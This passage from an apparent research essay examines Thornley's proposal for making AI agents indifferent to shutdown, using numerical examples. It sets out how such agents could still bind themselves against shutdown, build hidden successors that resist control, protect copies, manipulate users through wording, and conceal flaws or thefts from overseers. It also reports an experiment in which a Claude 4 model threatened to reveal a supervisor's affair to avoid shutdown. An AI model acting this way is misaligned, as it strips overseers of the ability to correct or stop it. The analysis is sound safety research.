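Here P(l | X) is the probability of length l given X. It doesn't affect a direct comparison of X with Y, because the agent ignores how likely each length is. But in the mixture, it determines X's weight in the average. Resisting shutdown after tails gives tails more weight among the long lives. Thornley's derivation of Neutrality+ avoids this problem by using a weaker version of independence, which applies only when X and Y give each length the same probability, so their weights are also the same.

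The violation matters because it makes the agent exploitable again. The agent could escape the simple money pump because it had no preference when it had to follow its plan. But after tails, an agent that follows Neutrality+ definitely prefers X to Y. Gustafsson's money pumps for independence assume complete preferences, which this agent has in deployment.

Suppose someone offers to sell the agent the robot for $0.10 before the toss. The robot will use $0.30 of electricity if the coin lands tails. The agent buys it, because buying scores 1.60 + 3.10 = 4.70, which is better than 4.50. If the coin lands tails, the seller offers to switch the robot off for $0.10 before it uses any electricity. The agent accepts, because this leaves it $0.20 better off at each length. It ends up with no working robot, having lost $0.10 if the coin landed heads or $0.20 if it landed tails.

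An agent that looked ahead would see that it was going to switch the robot off, and so would not buy it. But suppose the seller also offers a robot with no off switch for an extra $0.05. This one scores 4.60, so the agent buys it, paying $0.05 to remove an off switch that it could have chosen not to use.

The agent could save the $0.05 by sticking to its plan and letting an ordinary robot run. It could also change its preferences so that it would still want the robot to run after tails. Both lead it to resist shutdown. Avoiding the earlier money pumps did not require resisting shutdown, so this threat is more serious for Thornley's proposal. The threat also doesn't depend on a cunning seller, because an agent building its own robot would have the same reason to leave out the off switch.

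Thornley recognises that the threat of money pumps might lead an agent to change its preferences in this way, and he gives the same replies that he gives about the robot.

### Is binding costly enough?

Thornley first replies that binding, like resisting shutdown, uses up resources. His theory implies that a large enough loss will deter the agent. How large the loss will be and whether it will grow with the stakes are empirical questions.

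Some commitments may take little effort. A software agent might bind its future self with a short program that runs later under an account it can't access. The commenter who discussed the swap on Wentworth's post also listed ways an AI could gain control of its shutdown button without losing any time that mattered. It could do so when its operators had no work for it. Or the button might need regular maintenance, so that letting it fail would take less effort than keeping it working. In the coin-toss case, the agent could arrange in advance for maintenance to stop if the coin landed tails, which might even save money.

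The commenter's example of an AI making a long-term plan is more troubling. If the AI will be shut down tomorrow, a better plan won't help it achieve more, so it loses nothing by using some of its computing power to interfere with the button. It loses something only if it keeps running, which is also when it gains from the interference. Similarly, if the agent in the coin-toss case had to pay for its robot only when shutdown came at timestep 4, it would still earn $2 when shutdown came at timestep 3. Timestep dominance would then require it to build the robot at any price below $0.83. Thornley's argument therefore requires that binding leave the agent worse off at the right shutdown times, and by a large enough amount.

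The agent also has to expect that binding its future self will use resources. In the comments on *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, Thornley says he wants agents to satisfy timestep dominance relative to their own beliefs. He thinks designers can be confident that an agent believes resisting shutdown uses resources, because it needs such beliefs to do well in training. This argument is less convincing for precommitments, because an agent can learn from almost any task that time and energy are limited, but it may never have bound its future self during training. It could then badly underestimate the resources a precommitment would use.

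Experiments so far show little about what an agent would give up to bind its future self. In the main tests of shutdown resistance that Thorstad reviews, the model learns of a shutdown that someone has already planned or set up, so it isn't binding itself in advance.

People can make it harder for the agent to bind its future self, for example by stopping it from scheduling programs it can't cancel or by requiring approval for outside contracts. Thornley suggests deterring commitments by making them costly, and the theory supports him as long as the agent expects to bear the cost. But a fixed penalty that deters the agent when $3 is at stake will not deter it when $3,000 is.

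### Will people see it happening?

Thornley expects the agent to bind itself openly if binding takes few enough resources to be worthwhile. He compares two ways of building the robot. The covert way costs $1 and carries a 1 per cent risk of immediate shutdown. The overt way costs only $0.50, but people will almost certainly notice, and the risk of immediate shutdown is 99 per cent.

| | Covert | Overt |
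|---|---|---|
| Probability of immediate shutdown | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Earnings if shutdown is immediate | $0 | $0 |
| Average if shutdown comes at timestep 3 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Average if shutdown comes at timestep 4 | $2.33 | $2.83 |

The agent prefers the overt method by timestep dominance, because that method is no worse at any length and better at two of them. It prefers this method even though the method will almost certainly fail. At these prices, an agent with equal weights would build neither robot if it could also do nothing, because even the overt one costs more than $0.42. But it would use the overt method if that cost $0.25.

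The conclusion depends on people responding to an obvious robot by shutting the agent down. If they usually take the robot away and leave the agent running, losing the robot makes the agent worse off by its own standards, which gives it a reason to hide what it is doing. For example, an overt robot that costs $0.10 and that people remove nine times out of ten scores about 4.42, less than having no robot. A hidden robot that costs $0.25 and that nobody removes scores 4.83, so the agent will build the hidden one. Thornley thinks this situation is unlikely, because people who catch an agent doing something this worrying will probably just switch it off. That seems reasonable for a robot guarding a button but less certain for a suspicious program, which a busy operator might delete before letting the agent get back to work.

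Even if the agent has no reason to hide the commitment, people may miss it, just as they might miss a change to the agent's preferences during a routine update. They would notice a large machine being built, but a scheduled program might look like any other. Whether they notice depends on the kinds of commitment available and how closely they are watching.

### Shutting down on bad news

Thornley also considers the case in which the agent can make a commitment that uses few resources and is hard to detect. He expects the agent to commit to shutting itself down immediately unless it receives the very best news. If it then kept running for a long time, the outcome would nearly always be good for it, so it would gain little by also resisting shutdown.

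To test this with the coin toss, suppose the robot can also cause shutdown at timestep 3 if the coin lands heads. The agent has still earned $2 by then, so its average at that timestep doesn't change. The table gives its average earnings if shutdown comes at timestep 4, with and without resistance after tails.

| Chance that the robot causes shutdown after heads | No resistance after tails | Resistance after tails | Gain from resisting |
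|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.50 | $3.33 | $0.83 |
| 0.8 | $3.50 | $4.40 | $0.90 |
| 0.99 | $4.86 | $4.96 | $0.11 |

When shutdown after heads is almost certain, the figures support Thornley. Resistance adds only about $0.11, so with equal weights the agent would pay at most about $0.05 for it at each length. But when the robot succeeds only 80 per cent of the time, resistance adds $0.90, more than it adds when the robot does nothing after heads. The reply therefore works only if the agent can make its own shutdown after bad news almost certain. This may well be easier than overcoming people who want to switch it off, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

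Thornley calls such a commitment "fairly benign", and it is much less dangerous than a general commitment to resist shutdown. But it could still make the agent almost useless. Suppose an agent will soon learn whether its next job pays $10, which has a 99 per cent chance, or $100, which has a 1 per cent chance. The user expects $10.90. If the agent binds itself to shut down whenever the job pays $10, its average earnings when it keeps running rise to nearly $100, while the user's expected income falls to about $1. The agent gives no weight to how rarely it will run. It would also be causing its own shutdown, which Thornley's original statement of the shutdown problem rules out. However, people would soon notice an agent that kept switching itself off, and they could retrain it.

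Thornley adds that if the agent does commit to resisting shutdown if it gets the best possible news, it is only as likely to resist as it is to get that news. This limits how often people would face resistance, but not how much harm the resistance could do. For an agent with bad goals, the best possible news might be that it has gained enough power to achieve them, which is when people would most need to be able to shut it down.

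## Would the agent build successors that resist shutdown?

An agent could accept its own shutdown and still leave behind another system that resists being shut down. It might train a new agent, alter a copy of itself or hand its work to another system. A successor is a new or modified agent that pursues its maker's goals, and a subagent is one that works alongside its maker. A successor can help its maker without affecting when the maker shuts down, unlike the robot that acts on good news, which helps by changing that time.

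POST doesn't rule out building such successors, because a trajectory's length depends only on when the original agent receives its shutdown signal. Suppose the paperclip agent receives the signal at timestep 2 in each of two trajectories. In one, paperclip production ends there, while in the other a successor makes a million more paperclips over the next ten years. The trajectories have the same length, so POST allows the agent to prefer one of them. If the agent values every paperclip, no matter who makes it or when, it will prefer the trajectory with the successor.

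*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), an earlier account of the problem, did cover successors. It defines a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it. Such an agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. Any new agents it creates must also be corrigible.

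Thornley's notion of shutdownability doesn't include this last requirement, which matters for his fallback plan. In 2025, Thornley argued that designers need to get only POST right at the first attempt, because they can then shut the agent down and retrain it as often as they like. That works if the agent turns out to steal, but retraining it doesn't change a successor that is already running somewhere else. Designers may therefore also have to get the agent's attitude to successors right the first time. Hudson points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) that a corrigible agent is of little value if it soon replaces itself with a more capable one that isn't corrigible.

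### Copies and altered copies

Thornley accepts that an agent might create new agents just to make more paperclips. But the easiest way to do this is to copy its own parameters, and an exact copy would have the same preferences. The copy also wouldn't sacrifice anything to change when it shuts down.

This is reassuring about each copy's own shutdown, but it doesn't settle how one copy will treat another's. Call the original A and its copy B. To A, B is a machine that makes paperclips, and switching B off doesn't change the length of A's life. Suppose people are about to switch B off, and A expects to make 5 paperclips if its own shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late. If A protects B, A will make one fewer paperclip itself, but B will make 4 more before A shuts down, so the totals rise to 8 and 12. Timestep dominance therefore requires A to protect B, even though B would do nothing to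 protect itself, and B could have the same reason to protect A.

Designers could try to prevent this by defining length in terms of a signal that reaches every copy at once. Protecting B from that signal would only make a longer life more likely for both copies, which neither prefers to a shorter one. But people would then have to switch off all the copies together, because if they tried to stop only B, A would have the same reason to interfere as before.

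It is harder for an agent to make a copy that cares about when it is shut down than to make an exact copy. The agent has to change the copy's parameters without damaging its abilities, which Thornley thinks would probably require training. The agent would then have its own alignment problem, because the copy might not do what the agent wants. Thornley credits this point to the legal scholar Peter Salib.

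How much this deters the maker depends on its chances of success. Suppose an exact copy would add 4 paperclips no matter when the maker was shut down, while an altered successor would add 10 if it shared the maker's goal and none if it didn't. The maker will prefer the altered successor once it is more than 40 per cent confident of success. A less confident maker could keep an off switch for itself, which might produce a successor that obeys its maker but not people.

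Altering a copy is difficult even when the change is harmless. A maker that wants a more capable successor has to retrain the copy, and the retraining may remove its disregard for shutdown. In 2024, Thornley described his method for instilling POST as one change to an otherwise ordinary training set-up. If that description is right, a maker could save some work by leaving the change out.

Thornley adds that it will be much easier to watch for agents creating non-neutral agents, and to train them not to, than to do the same for every possible kind of resistance to shutdown. This is plausible if an agent needs a large training run to create a successor and has no other reason to start one. It is less plausible if the agent's job is to train other models, since one more run might not attract attention.

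### Not caring what happens after shutdown

Thornley's 2024 post gives an argument that doesn't depend on how hard successors are to build. A subagent that obeys shutdown commands and one that resists them behave in much the same way until people want to shut them down. Thornley expects that the agent that builds the subagent will itself shut down soon after that, and will know this. If it doesn't care what happens after its own shutdown, the two subagents differ only in a period that doesn't matter to it.

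Suppose building a subagent takes as much effort as making half a paperclip. The subagent makes one paperclip before an early shutdown and two before a late one. If it resists shutdown, it makes another 20 after its maker is shut down.

| | Total by an early shutdown | Total by a late shutdown | Made after the maker's shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subagent | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Obedient subagent | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
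| Resisting subagent | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 |

An agent that counts every paperclip will build the resisting subagent, because that subagent yields 20 more paperclips no matter when the maker is shut down. An agent that ignores the last column is indifferent between the two subagents. It has no reason to choose the resisting one over the obedient one, or the reverse, and on Thornley's behavioural definition it would pick between them at random.

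Small differences in effort would then decide which kind of subagent the agent builds. Hudson gives two reasons why a corrigible agent might build subagents that aren't corrigible. They may be easier to make, for example because corrigibility takes extra training, and they may be more useful, because nobody can change their goals. Thornley's proposal deals mainly with their usefulness. If making the subagent obedient took an extra tenth of a paperclip, the totals for that option would fall to 1.4 and 4.4, and timestep dominance would require the agent to build the resisting one. Designers could avoid this by supplying obedient subagents ready-made. With no construction effort, the totals would be 2 and 5, and the agent would use the ready-made subagents.

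A POST-agent also lacks one reason that an ordinary maximiser might have for building obedient subagents. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that puts extra effort into making a subagent corrigible to help convince its programmers that the agent itself is corrigible, so that they are less likely to press its shutdown button. A POST-agent sees no benefit in making shutdown less likely.

Thornley's argument also assumes that people will want to shut down the maker and its subagents at about the same time. But people might prefer to shut down a troublesome subagent and leave its maker running. Suppose they try to shut down the subagent early in one in five of the cases where the maker is shut down late. An obedient subagent then misses its second paperclip, which lowers its average across the late-shutdown cases to 4.3. If resisting takes no effort, a resisting subagent still averages 4.5,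 so it timestep-dominates the obedient one even for a maker that cares about nothing after its own shutdown. People could threaten to shut the maker down as well, but the maker would give the threat no weight.

The shutdown signal may also never arrive, which would leave the maker with no period after shutdown to ignore. If a car runs over a robot, the robot stops working but may never receive the signal. In that case, everything made by a replacement it had built would count. The definition of length that gives the robot a reason to look before crossing the road therefore also gives it a reason to keep a replacement ready. A replacement that people can't switch off will probably make more paperclips than one they can.

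Designers would also have to make the agent indifferent to what happens after shutdown, because POST doesn't imply that indifference. Thornley wrote that they would need to find some way to train it. In his numerical examples, he assumes it by counting only what the agent achieves before shutdown. In his training set-up, each episode ends when the agent learns that shutdown comes next, and the agent earns reward for what it did during the episode. An agent that cared about later results could earn just as much, unless it had to choose between a gain during the episode and a larger gain after it. Designers would have to include such choices and reward the agent for taking the earlier gain.

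If this training worked, it could make the agent less useful. Suppose a money-making agent can write a program that earns its user $10 before the agent shuts down and $100 afterwards, or one that earns $11 before the shutdown and nothing afterwards. The indifferent agent writes the second program, although the user would prefer the first. It would also have no reason to leave things in a safe state for people to take over. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt's requirements for corrigibility, which Hudson summarises, include that people can shut an agent down without causing harm.

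### Greenblatt's hidden successor

In comments on Thornley's 2024 post, Greenblatt imagines an agent that follows timestep dominance and does care about results after its own shutdown. It wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run, so it plans to build a successor with the same goal and no shutdown button. It could build the successor openly, in whatever way takes the least effort, or put extra effort into keeping it secret.

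Timestep dominance does not rule out keeping the successor secret, because secrecy benefits the maker in cases where its own shutdown comes late. People who found out about the successor would shut down the maker and fight the successor. The maker ignores the first effect but not the second, which would occur even if the maker kept running until the successor was ready. Without that second effect, timestep dominance would seem to rule out secrecy, which uses resources and makes early shutdown less likely.

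Greenblatt gives no figures, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose early shutdown comes before the successor is ready and late shutdown comes after. The agent makes 10 paperclips itself, or 9 if it puts effort into hiding the successor. The successor will make 1,000 if it survives people's opposition and none if it doesn't. Its chance of surviving is 30 per cent if the agent builds it openly and 90 per cent if the agent hides it.

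| | Open | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if the maker's shutdown comes early | 10 (probability 0.95) | 9 (probability 0.05) |
| Paperclips if the maker's shutdown comes late | 310 (probability 0.05) | 909 (probability 0.95) |

Open construction yields one more paperclip than hidden construction if shutdown comes early, but 599 fewer if it comes late, so neither timestep-dominates the other. Under Neutrality+, with paperclips counting equally whether shutdown comes early or late, hidden construction scores 918 and open construction scores 320, so the agent hides the construction.

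In Greenblatt's version, the successor still follows timestep dominance with respect to its maker's shutdown button. This doesn't help people who need to stop the successor itself, so it matters whether a new agent has learned to have no preference about its own shutdown or only about its maker's.

If the agent didn't care what happened after its own shutdown, the counterexample would be weaker but could still hold. Suppose the agent counts only the paperclips that exist when it is shut down, and a surviving successor could make 20 before a late shutdown. If shutdown comes late, open construction then yields 16 paperclips and hidden construction yields 27, so the agent still hides the successor under Neutrality+. If the successor could make only one paperclip in that time, open construction would yield 10.3 and hidden construction 9.9. Open construction would then be better whenever shutdown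 came.

Greenblatt calls this a worst-case counterexample and acknowledges that its exact assumptions might not be realistic. He uses it to show that the proposal's guarantee fails in at least one case, so he expects it to fail in others.

Thornley replied that if an agent openly does what it wants and people don't shut it down, this suggests they are more willing to cooperate than the agent had thought. So when the agent considers what would happen if it acted openly and was shut down late, it should expect less opposition to the successor.

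To see when this reply succeeds, suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that people would welcome the successor. If they would welcome it, they leave the maker running, and the successor is certain to make its 1,000 paperclips. If they would oppose it, they try to shut the maker down before it finishes building the successor, and they fail with probability f. Given that the maker built the successor openly and is still running when the successor is ready, the probability that people welcome it is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98f). The hidden successor's prospects do not change.

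| Chance that opponents fail to stop the maker in time (f) | Chance that people welcome the successor, given late shutdown | Open: paperclips if late | Hidden: paperclips if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 513 | 909 |
| 1% | 67% | 780 | 909 |
| 0.2% | 91% | 948 | 909 |

Thornley's reply works in the bottom row. Open construction yields more paperclips whether shutdown comes early or late, so the agent has no reason to hide the successor. This happens only if late shutdown makes it at least 86 per cent likely that people welcome the successor. The threshold is lower if secrecy is less effective. If a hidden successor had only an even chance of surviving, it would yield 509 paperclips, fewer than open construction yields in any row.

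Greenblatt answered that it is extremely unclear what the main reason would be for people not shutting the agent down in such unlikely circumstances. The outcome in the table depends on whether it is more likely that people approve or that they disapprove but fail to act, both of which are improbable. They might fail to act because they didn't understand what they were seeing, because the button was broken, or because the agent was more powerful than anyone had realised. They might also keep the original agent running to study it, while doing all they could to destroy its successor.

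Thornley is right that survival after acting openly is evidence of consent, but the designers need to know how strong the agent will consider that evidence. They can't easily find out, because the agent will hardly ever have survived after acting openly. Greenblatt suggested, and later rejected, guaranteeing a small chance that people let the agent do whatever it wants. This would help by making consent the most likely explanation for the agent's survival. Hudson shares Greenblatt's concern that very unlikely events can heavily influence the agent's choices. In the bottom row, if the agent builds its successor openly, it is shut down late only about 2 per cent of the time, yet what happens in those cases determines whether it chooses to hide the successor.

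### Training agents to build only corrigible successors

Designers could instead train the agent to value building only corrigible subagents as an end in itself. In 2024, Thornley expected that full corrigibility would require this, and he saw three obstacles. People might reward the wrong behaviour by mistake, the agent might learn an unintended goal, or it might pretend to have learned the intended one. He thinks his proposal makes the last two less serious.

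Thornley explains why using the related example of repairing a broken shutdown button. Suppose a proper repair means connecting ten wires, but training has left the agent with an impulse that connecting nine would satisfy. An agent that maximises money has a strong reason to stop at nine, because a working button would make early shutdown more likely. A POST-agent doesn't mind early shutdown, so it lacks that reason. Similarly, an agent that doesn't care what happens after its shutdown has little reason to build subagents that only look corrigible, or to behave deceptively in training so that it can build other kinds of subagent later. Thornley says he is still uncertain about much of this.

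The argument rests on the assumption that the sham takes as much effort as the real thing. But connecting nine wires would normally take less work than connecting ten, and giving a subagent a button that it ignores may take less work than training it to obey. Thornley's case for shutdownability relies on the agent caring about even tiny losses of resources, so it would also care about these savings. He suggests checking how the agent treats the button with "honest tests", an idea from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, such as offering the agent some computing power to spend on anything it wants. Designers could use the same test to see what kinds of subagents it builds.

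Soares and colleagues were sceptical of adding penalties to an agent's goals, including a penalty for building new agents without shutdown buttons. They argued that an agent that still gains from the forbidden result will look for exotic ways of getting it that the penalty doesn't cover. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling device to counteract the heat. The objection is serious for an agent that cares about the long run, since it could gain a great deal from a successor that people can't stop. It matters less for an agent that doesn't care what happens after its shutdown, because such an agent would usually gain only a little saved effort or some extra output while it was still running.

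Rubi Hudson's 2024 post *Simplifying Corrigibility* proposed removing successors from the definition of corrigibility. A successor that nobody could stop would be a disaster, as would a nuclear war or an asteroid that the agent steered into the Earth. Hudson regards all of these as failures of "safe exploration" and would give the agent goals that favour low-impact, reversible outcomes. In Hudson's view, designers can express such goals by ranking possible states of the world, but can't easily express a willingness to accept shutdown that way. Hudson would therefore use "corrigibility" to mean only that willingness. Thornley cites Hudson's reasons in support of his own focus on shutdownability.

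This division of labour suits POST well because POST leaves designers free to choose almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length. They could teach the agent to rank every trajectory in which it builds an unstoppable successor below every trajectory of the same length in which it doesn't. But Hudson had no ready-made way to train a preference for low impact, and knew of hardly anyone working on it. Nayebi's design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* has separate components for deference, keeping the off-switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself, and ranks them so that no gain on a lower one can outweigh a loss on a higher one.

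Max Harms, who thinks corrigibility should be the only goal people give to a potentially superintelligent AI, questioned Hudson's division in the comments on *Simplifying Corrigibility*. He asked how anyone could tell, from the physical state of the universe in 100 years, whether an AI had manipulated him in 2032. Hudson conceded that we don't yet have the right tools, but hoped that a preference for low impact could prevent manipulation in the short term. Harms also saw little reason to put goals that depend on history in a category of their own, because training an agent to care about history is easy and common. A robot can learn to do backflips even though its final position doesn't show how many it has done. Hudson replied that training teaches a robot only some kinds of backflip, whereas a ban on manipulation has to cover every kind of manipulation.

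Harms's question is less of a problem for successors than for manipulation. An unstoppable successor that is still running is part of the final state of the world, so a ranking of final states can count it as bad. A successor that ran for a year and then deleted itself would be harder to catch this way. Hudson's reply about backflips is a bigger problem, because it applies equally to training an agent to build only corrigible subagents. The training would cover some ways of delegating work, and a capable agent might find others.

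By 2025, Hudson had a method that does extend to successors. It starts from an imaginary agent that can refuse any change to its goals, including shutdown, and loses nothing by refusing. Such an agent has no reason to put effort into disabling its off-switch. The real agent is rewarded for each action based on how well that action would serve its original goal if it refused all changes, and it gets a small bonus for accepting them. It therefore chooses the same actions as the imaginary agent but lets people change its goals or shut it down.

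To cover successors, Hudson also lets the imaginary agent refuse changes to every agent it creates, every agent those create, and so on. A corrigible successor is then no less useful to its maker than one that resists, because the calculation assumes that nobody will change either of them. But the corrigible one may take more effort to build, so Hudson adds a penalty for building a successor that isn't corrigible, larger than anything the maker could gain by building it.

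Hudson proves that this penalty works in a model where designers already know which actions create successors that aren't corrigible. In practice, designers would have to decide what counts as creating an agent, and they would need a system through which a maker could refuse changes to all its descendants. The paper's two experiments, in simple grid worlds, test whether an agent accepts its own shutdown or a change to its own goals, but don't involve successors. The penalty also has a drawback like the one Soares and colleagues described. Hudson points out that the more performance the maker loses by avoiding successors that aren't corrigible, the more it would be willing to give up to escape the penalty on a technicality.

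## Would the agent manipulate the people who control shutdown?

An agent can avoid being shut down by influencing the person who would do it. Thorstad describes an experiment on Anthropic's language model Claude 4. The model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

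An agent that follows timestep dominance would not send such a threat if the threat's only effect were to delay shutdown. Threats and emotional appeals take time that the agent could spend on its goal, and it does not value a higher chance of late shutdown. For the same reason, it won't spend time provoking people into pressing the button.

This result doesn't require designers to define manipulation. Thornley points out that an agent resists shutdown if it avoids being switched off by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user. To train an agent to be averse to resisting shutdown, designers would have to teach it that distinction, which depends on complex human preferences. A POST-agent ignores how its actions affect the odds of shutdown, whether through flattery or good work. The difficult cases are those where influencing people takes no effort or brings the agent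 something besides more time.

### Penalties other than shutdown

Because the agent doesn't care when it is shut down, it won't plead to stay on, but it also won't behave well in order to stay on. If it can either earn $1 by working or steal $2, it steals, even though the theft makes early shutdown almost certain. Fear of losing their job might keep an employee honest, but the threat of shutdown doesn't deter this agent.

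Thornley replies that any agent that isn't fully aligned will sometimes do things people dislike, and that people can switch this one off and retrain it. In his example, retraining lowers the value the agent places on the theft from 2 to 0. Working then yields 1 or 101, depending on when shutdown comes, and stealing yields 0 or 100, so the agent works. The new aversion to theft doesn't change the agent's attitude to the button, because neither guarding the button nor leaving it alone involves theft.

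Whether the agent hides the theft in the meantime depends on how people punish it. If they only shut it down, hiding the theft would waste effort. But if they fine it, the agent loses money whether shutdown comes early or late. Suppose people fine the agent $3 for theft 90 per cent of the time if it steals openly and 10 per cent of the time if it spends $0.50 on a cover-up. The table gives its expected earnings before the later $100, which it receives in every case if it is still running.

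| | If people impose only the fine | If people only shut the agent down |
|---|---|---|
| Work | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Steal openly | −$0.70 | $2.00 |
| Steal and cover it up | $1.20 | $1.50 |

Because the fine would deter open theft, the agent steals and deceives the people who enforce the rule. Although shutdown doesn't deter the theft, it gives the agent no reason to lie about it.

This also limits Thornley's 2024 claim that agents satisfying timestep dominance won't hide misaligned preferences after deployment. The claim holds if people respond to the truth by shutting the agent down and then retraining it. If they would instead retrain it while it was running, or take away some of its responsibilities, telling the truth could leave it with fewer paperclips however long it ran before shutdown, which would give it a reason to lie.

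### Two wordings

A commenter on Thornley's 2024 post asked about influence that takes no extra effort. Suppose a model is better than any human at persuasion and can finish a sentence in two ways. Both make the same progress towards its goal, but one also makes the user more reluctant to press the shutdown button. With many such opportunities, the model might manipulate its users into never shutting it down.

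Thornley accepted that timestep dominance doesn't rule this out. He hoped people could ensure that preventing shutdown always takes a little effort, but allowed that this may not always be possible. He added that the agent would have no preference between the two wordings and would choose randomly, so it wouldn't reliably delay shutdown rather than hasten it.

Choosing between two wordings at random works well if they push the user in opposite directions, but it only slows the drift if one of them has no effect. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the user will press the button, and the agent tosses a coin to choose the wording of each of 100 messages. If one wording lowers the chance by a hundredth of its current value and the other raises it by a hundredth, the effects nearly cancel out. If the second wording has no effect, about 50 messages push the user the same way, and the chance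 of a press falls to about 30 per cent. It would fall to 18 per cent if the agent used the persuasive wording every time.

The agent may not choose the two wordings equally often. On Thornley's definition, an agent that picks the persuasive wording 95 per cent of the time still lacks a preference. When the two wordings are equally good, the agent sacrifices nothing by favouring one, so this bias alone determines how often the user reads the persuasive wording. Training the agent to vary the length of its trajectories may not correct the bias, because every length remains possible with either wording.

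Thornley doesn't estimate how often exact ties would occur. An agent that cares only about paperclips might face them constantly, since most ways of phrasing an email to a supplier will produce the same number of paperclips. An assistant that cares about clarity, tone and the user's mood would rarely find two wordings exactly equal. But rare ties offer little reassurance, because without a tie the agent would reliably choose whichever wording was slightly better for its task. That may often be the more persuasive wording, since a user who likes the agent will probably answer its questions sooner and approve more of its requests.

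Small differences can also help designers. Thornley suggests training the agent to dislike resisting shutdown, as an extra safeguard, and argues that even a weak and patchy aversion would give it some reason not to resist. If the agent is otherwise exactly indifferent between two wordings, the slightest aversion to the manipulative one is enough to make it choose the other. But the agent would have to recognise that the wording is manipulative, and it has no reason to put effort into finding out. It therefore won't search for the phrase most likely to stop the user from pressing the button, but it may use that phrase without knowing its effect.

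### Deception that helps the project

In a comment on Thornley's 2024 post, Greenblatt argued that agents will naturally avoid shutdown as a side effect of tricking people, manipulating them or hiding things from them, because these will often be good ways to pursue a goal given a particular shutdown time. Thornley used the word "incidental" for cases in which an agent interferes with the shutdown button as a by-product of doing something else. Greenblatt agreed that avoiding shutdown in this way technically counts as incidental, but didn't think the word described it well.

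Suppose a money-making agent is running a construction project and discovers a flaw in the design. If it reports the flaw, the owners will cut back the project and probably switch the agent off. If it spends $1 hiding the flaw, the project will continue as planned.

| | Report the flaw | Hide the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings if shutdown comes early | $3 (probability 0.7) | $2 (probability 0.1) |
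| Earnings if shutdown comes late | $5 (probability 0.3) | $10 (probability 0.9) |

Neither option timestep-dominates the other. Under Neutrality+, with a dollar counting equally at both lengths, hiding the flaw scores 12 and reporting it scores 8, so the agent hides it. It would do the same if the owners were not considering switching it off. But hiding the flaw leaves the owners without the information they need to decide whether to switch it off.

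The agent is deceiving the owners deliberately here, since it has to predict what they will believe and its plan works only if they believe it. Only the effect on shutdown is incidental, and even that is no coincidence, because facts that would make people cut back a project would often also make them switch off the agent in charge of it. Greenblatt's complaint about the word therefore seems right.

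Greenblatt also thought the problem arises only if the agent has a further rule for choosing when timestep dominance doesn't settle the choice. On this view, an agent without such a rule would avoid the problem but would be crippled, because it wouldn't invest. But the problem can arise without a further rule. If hiding the flaw took no effort, the agent would earn $3 or $11 by hiding it, compared with $3 or $5 by reporting it, so timestep dominance alone would require the deception.

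As in Greenblatt's example of a hidden successor, the lie helps the agent because people who knew the truth would obstruct its work but leave it running for a time. People who catch an agent building a robot to guard its shutdown button may well shut it down. A manager who hears about a design flaw is more likely to change the design and keep the agent, so ordinary work may give an agent more reasons to deceive than dramatic misbehaviour does.

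### A stipend for the user

An agent could also influence its user without deceiving anyone. A commenter on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* imagined an AI whose goal is to make money for its user, and which influences the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs a money-making AI. The commenter asked whether the AI is making money legitimately or bribing the user to keep it running, and how anyone could tell.

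One commenter suggested that, with good enough tools for interpreting neural networks, people could check whether the AI's reasoning included the lower chance of a button press and, if so, whether it treated this as an advantage, a drawback or a neutral side effect. Another objected that intentions are hard to judge even in humans. A revolutionary may sincerely want only to overthrow an unjust hierarchy and still end up in power, perhaps because evolution favoured behaviours that bring power even when people don't consciously want it. Someone else questioned whether an AI would have the concept of a shutdown button.

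Designers could learn something about the agent's aims by observing which of two equal stipends it campaigns for. One stipend stops when the user switches the AI off, and the other continues. An agent that counts only the money its user receives before shutdown gains equally from both. If the stipend that stops is slightly harder to win, a POST-agent will campaign for the other one, while an agent that wants to keep running might accept the extra work to win the one that stops.

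The user would still have an incentive to keep the agent running, however, even knowing that the agent has no wish to stay on. If a stipend that stops at shutdown were slightly easier to win than one that doesn't, the POST-agent would campaign for the first. The user would then lose money by pressing the button, just as if the agent had planned the stipend as a bribe.

### A factory over the button

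An agent can block shutdown without influencing anyone. In 2024, Thornley imagined one that builds a lemonade stand on top of the shutdown button because that happens to be the best place to sell lemonade. In his 2025 version, the agent builds a paperclip factory there. His usual argument relies on blocking shutdown taking effort away from the agent's goal. It fails here because building the factory somewhere less convenient would leave the agent with fewer paperclips.

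Thornley considers this a minor problem because the agent isn't trying to stop people from reaching the button. If the button were elsewhere, the agent would leave it alone. He recommends having several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. For example, if the agent had a 5 per cent chance of blocking each of three independent methods, the chance of it blocking all three would be 1 in 8,000.

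People would need to use one of the other shutdown methods before they tried to move the factory. Suppose the agent will make 10 paperclips if shutdown comes early and 20 if it comes late, but only 6 or 12 if people demolish the factory. Suppose also that protecting the factory takes effort that could have made one paperclip, which leaves the agent with 9 or 19. Timestep dominance then requires the agent to protect the factory, even though it blocked the button by accident and doesn't care about the button. With a second switch, people could turn the agent off first and clear the site later.

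Extra switches are much less useful against deception. If the agent has convinced everyone that the construction project is going well, nobody will use any of them. The figure of one in 8,000 holds only if each method fails for a separate reason, but a false report can make all three fail at once. People would also need sources of information that don't depend on the agent, such as an inspector who visits the site.

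An inspector would also make the flaw harder to hide. In the construction example, the agent would report the flaw if hiding it cost more than $3 whether shutdown came early or late. The amount needed to deter the agent would grow with the money at stake, as it does for the robot that acts on good news.

### Surviving as evidence of power

An agent may also try to influence its overseers because success would tell it something about itself. In Thornley's case, surviving after resisting shutdown would be evidence that the agent is powerful, and the evidence would be strongest if the attempt was feeble. The table gives the figures for this case, including those for the feeble attempt.

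| | Allow | Resist with many resources | Resist with few resources |
|---|---|---|---|
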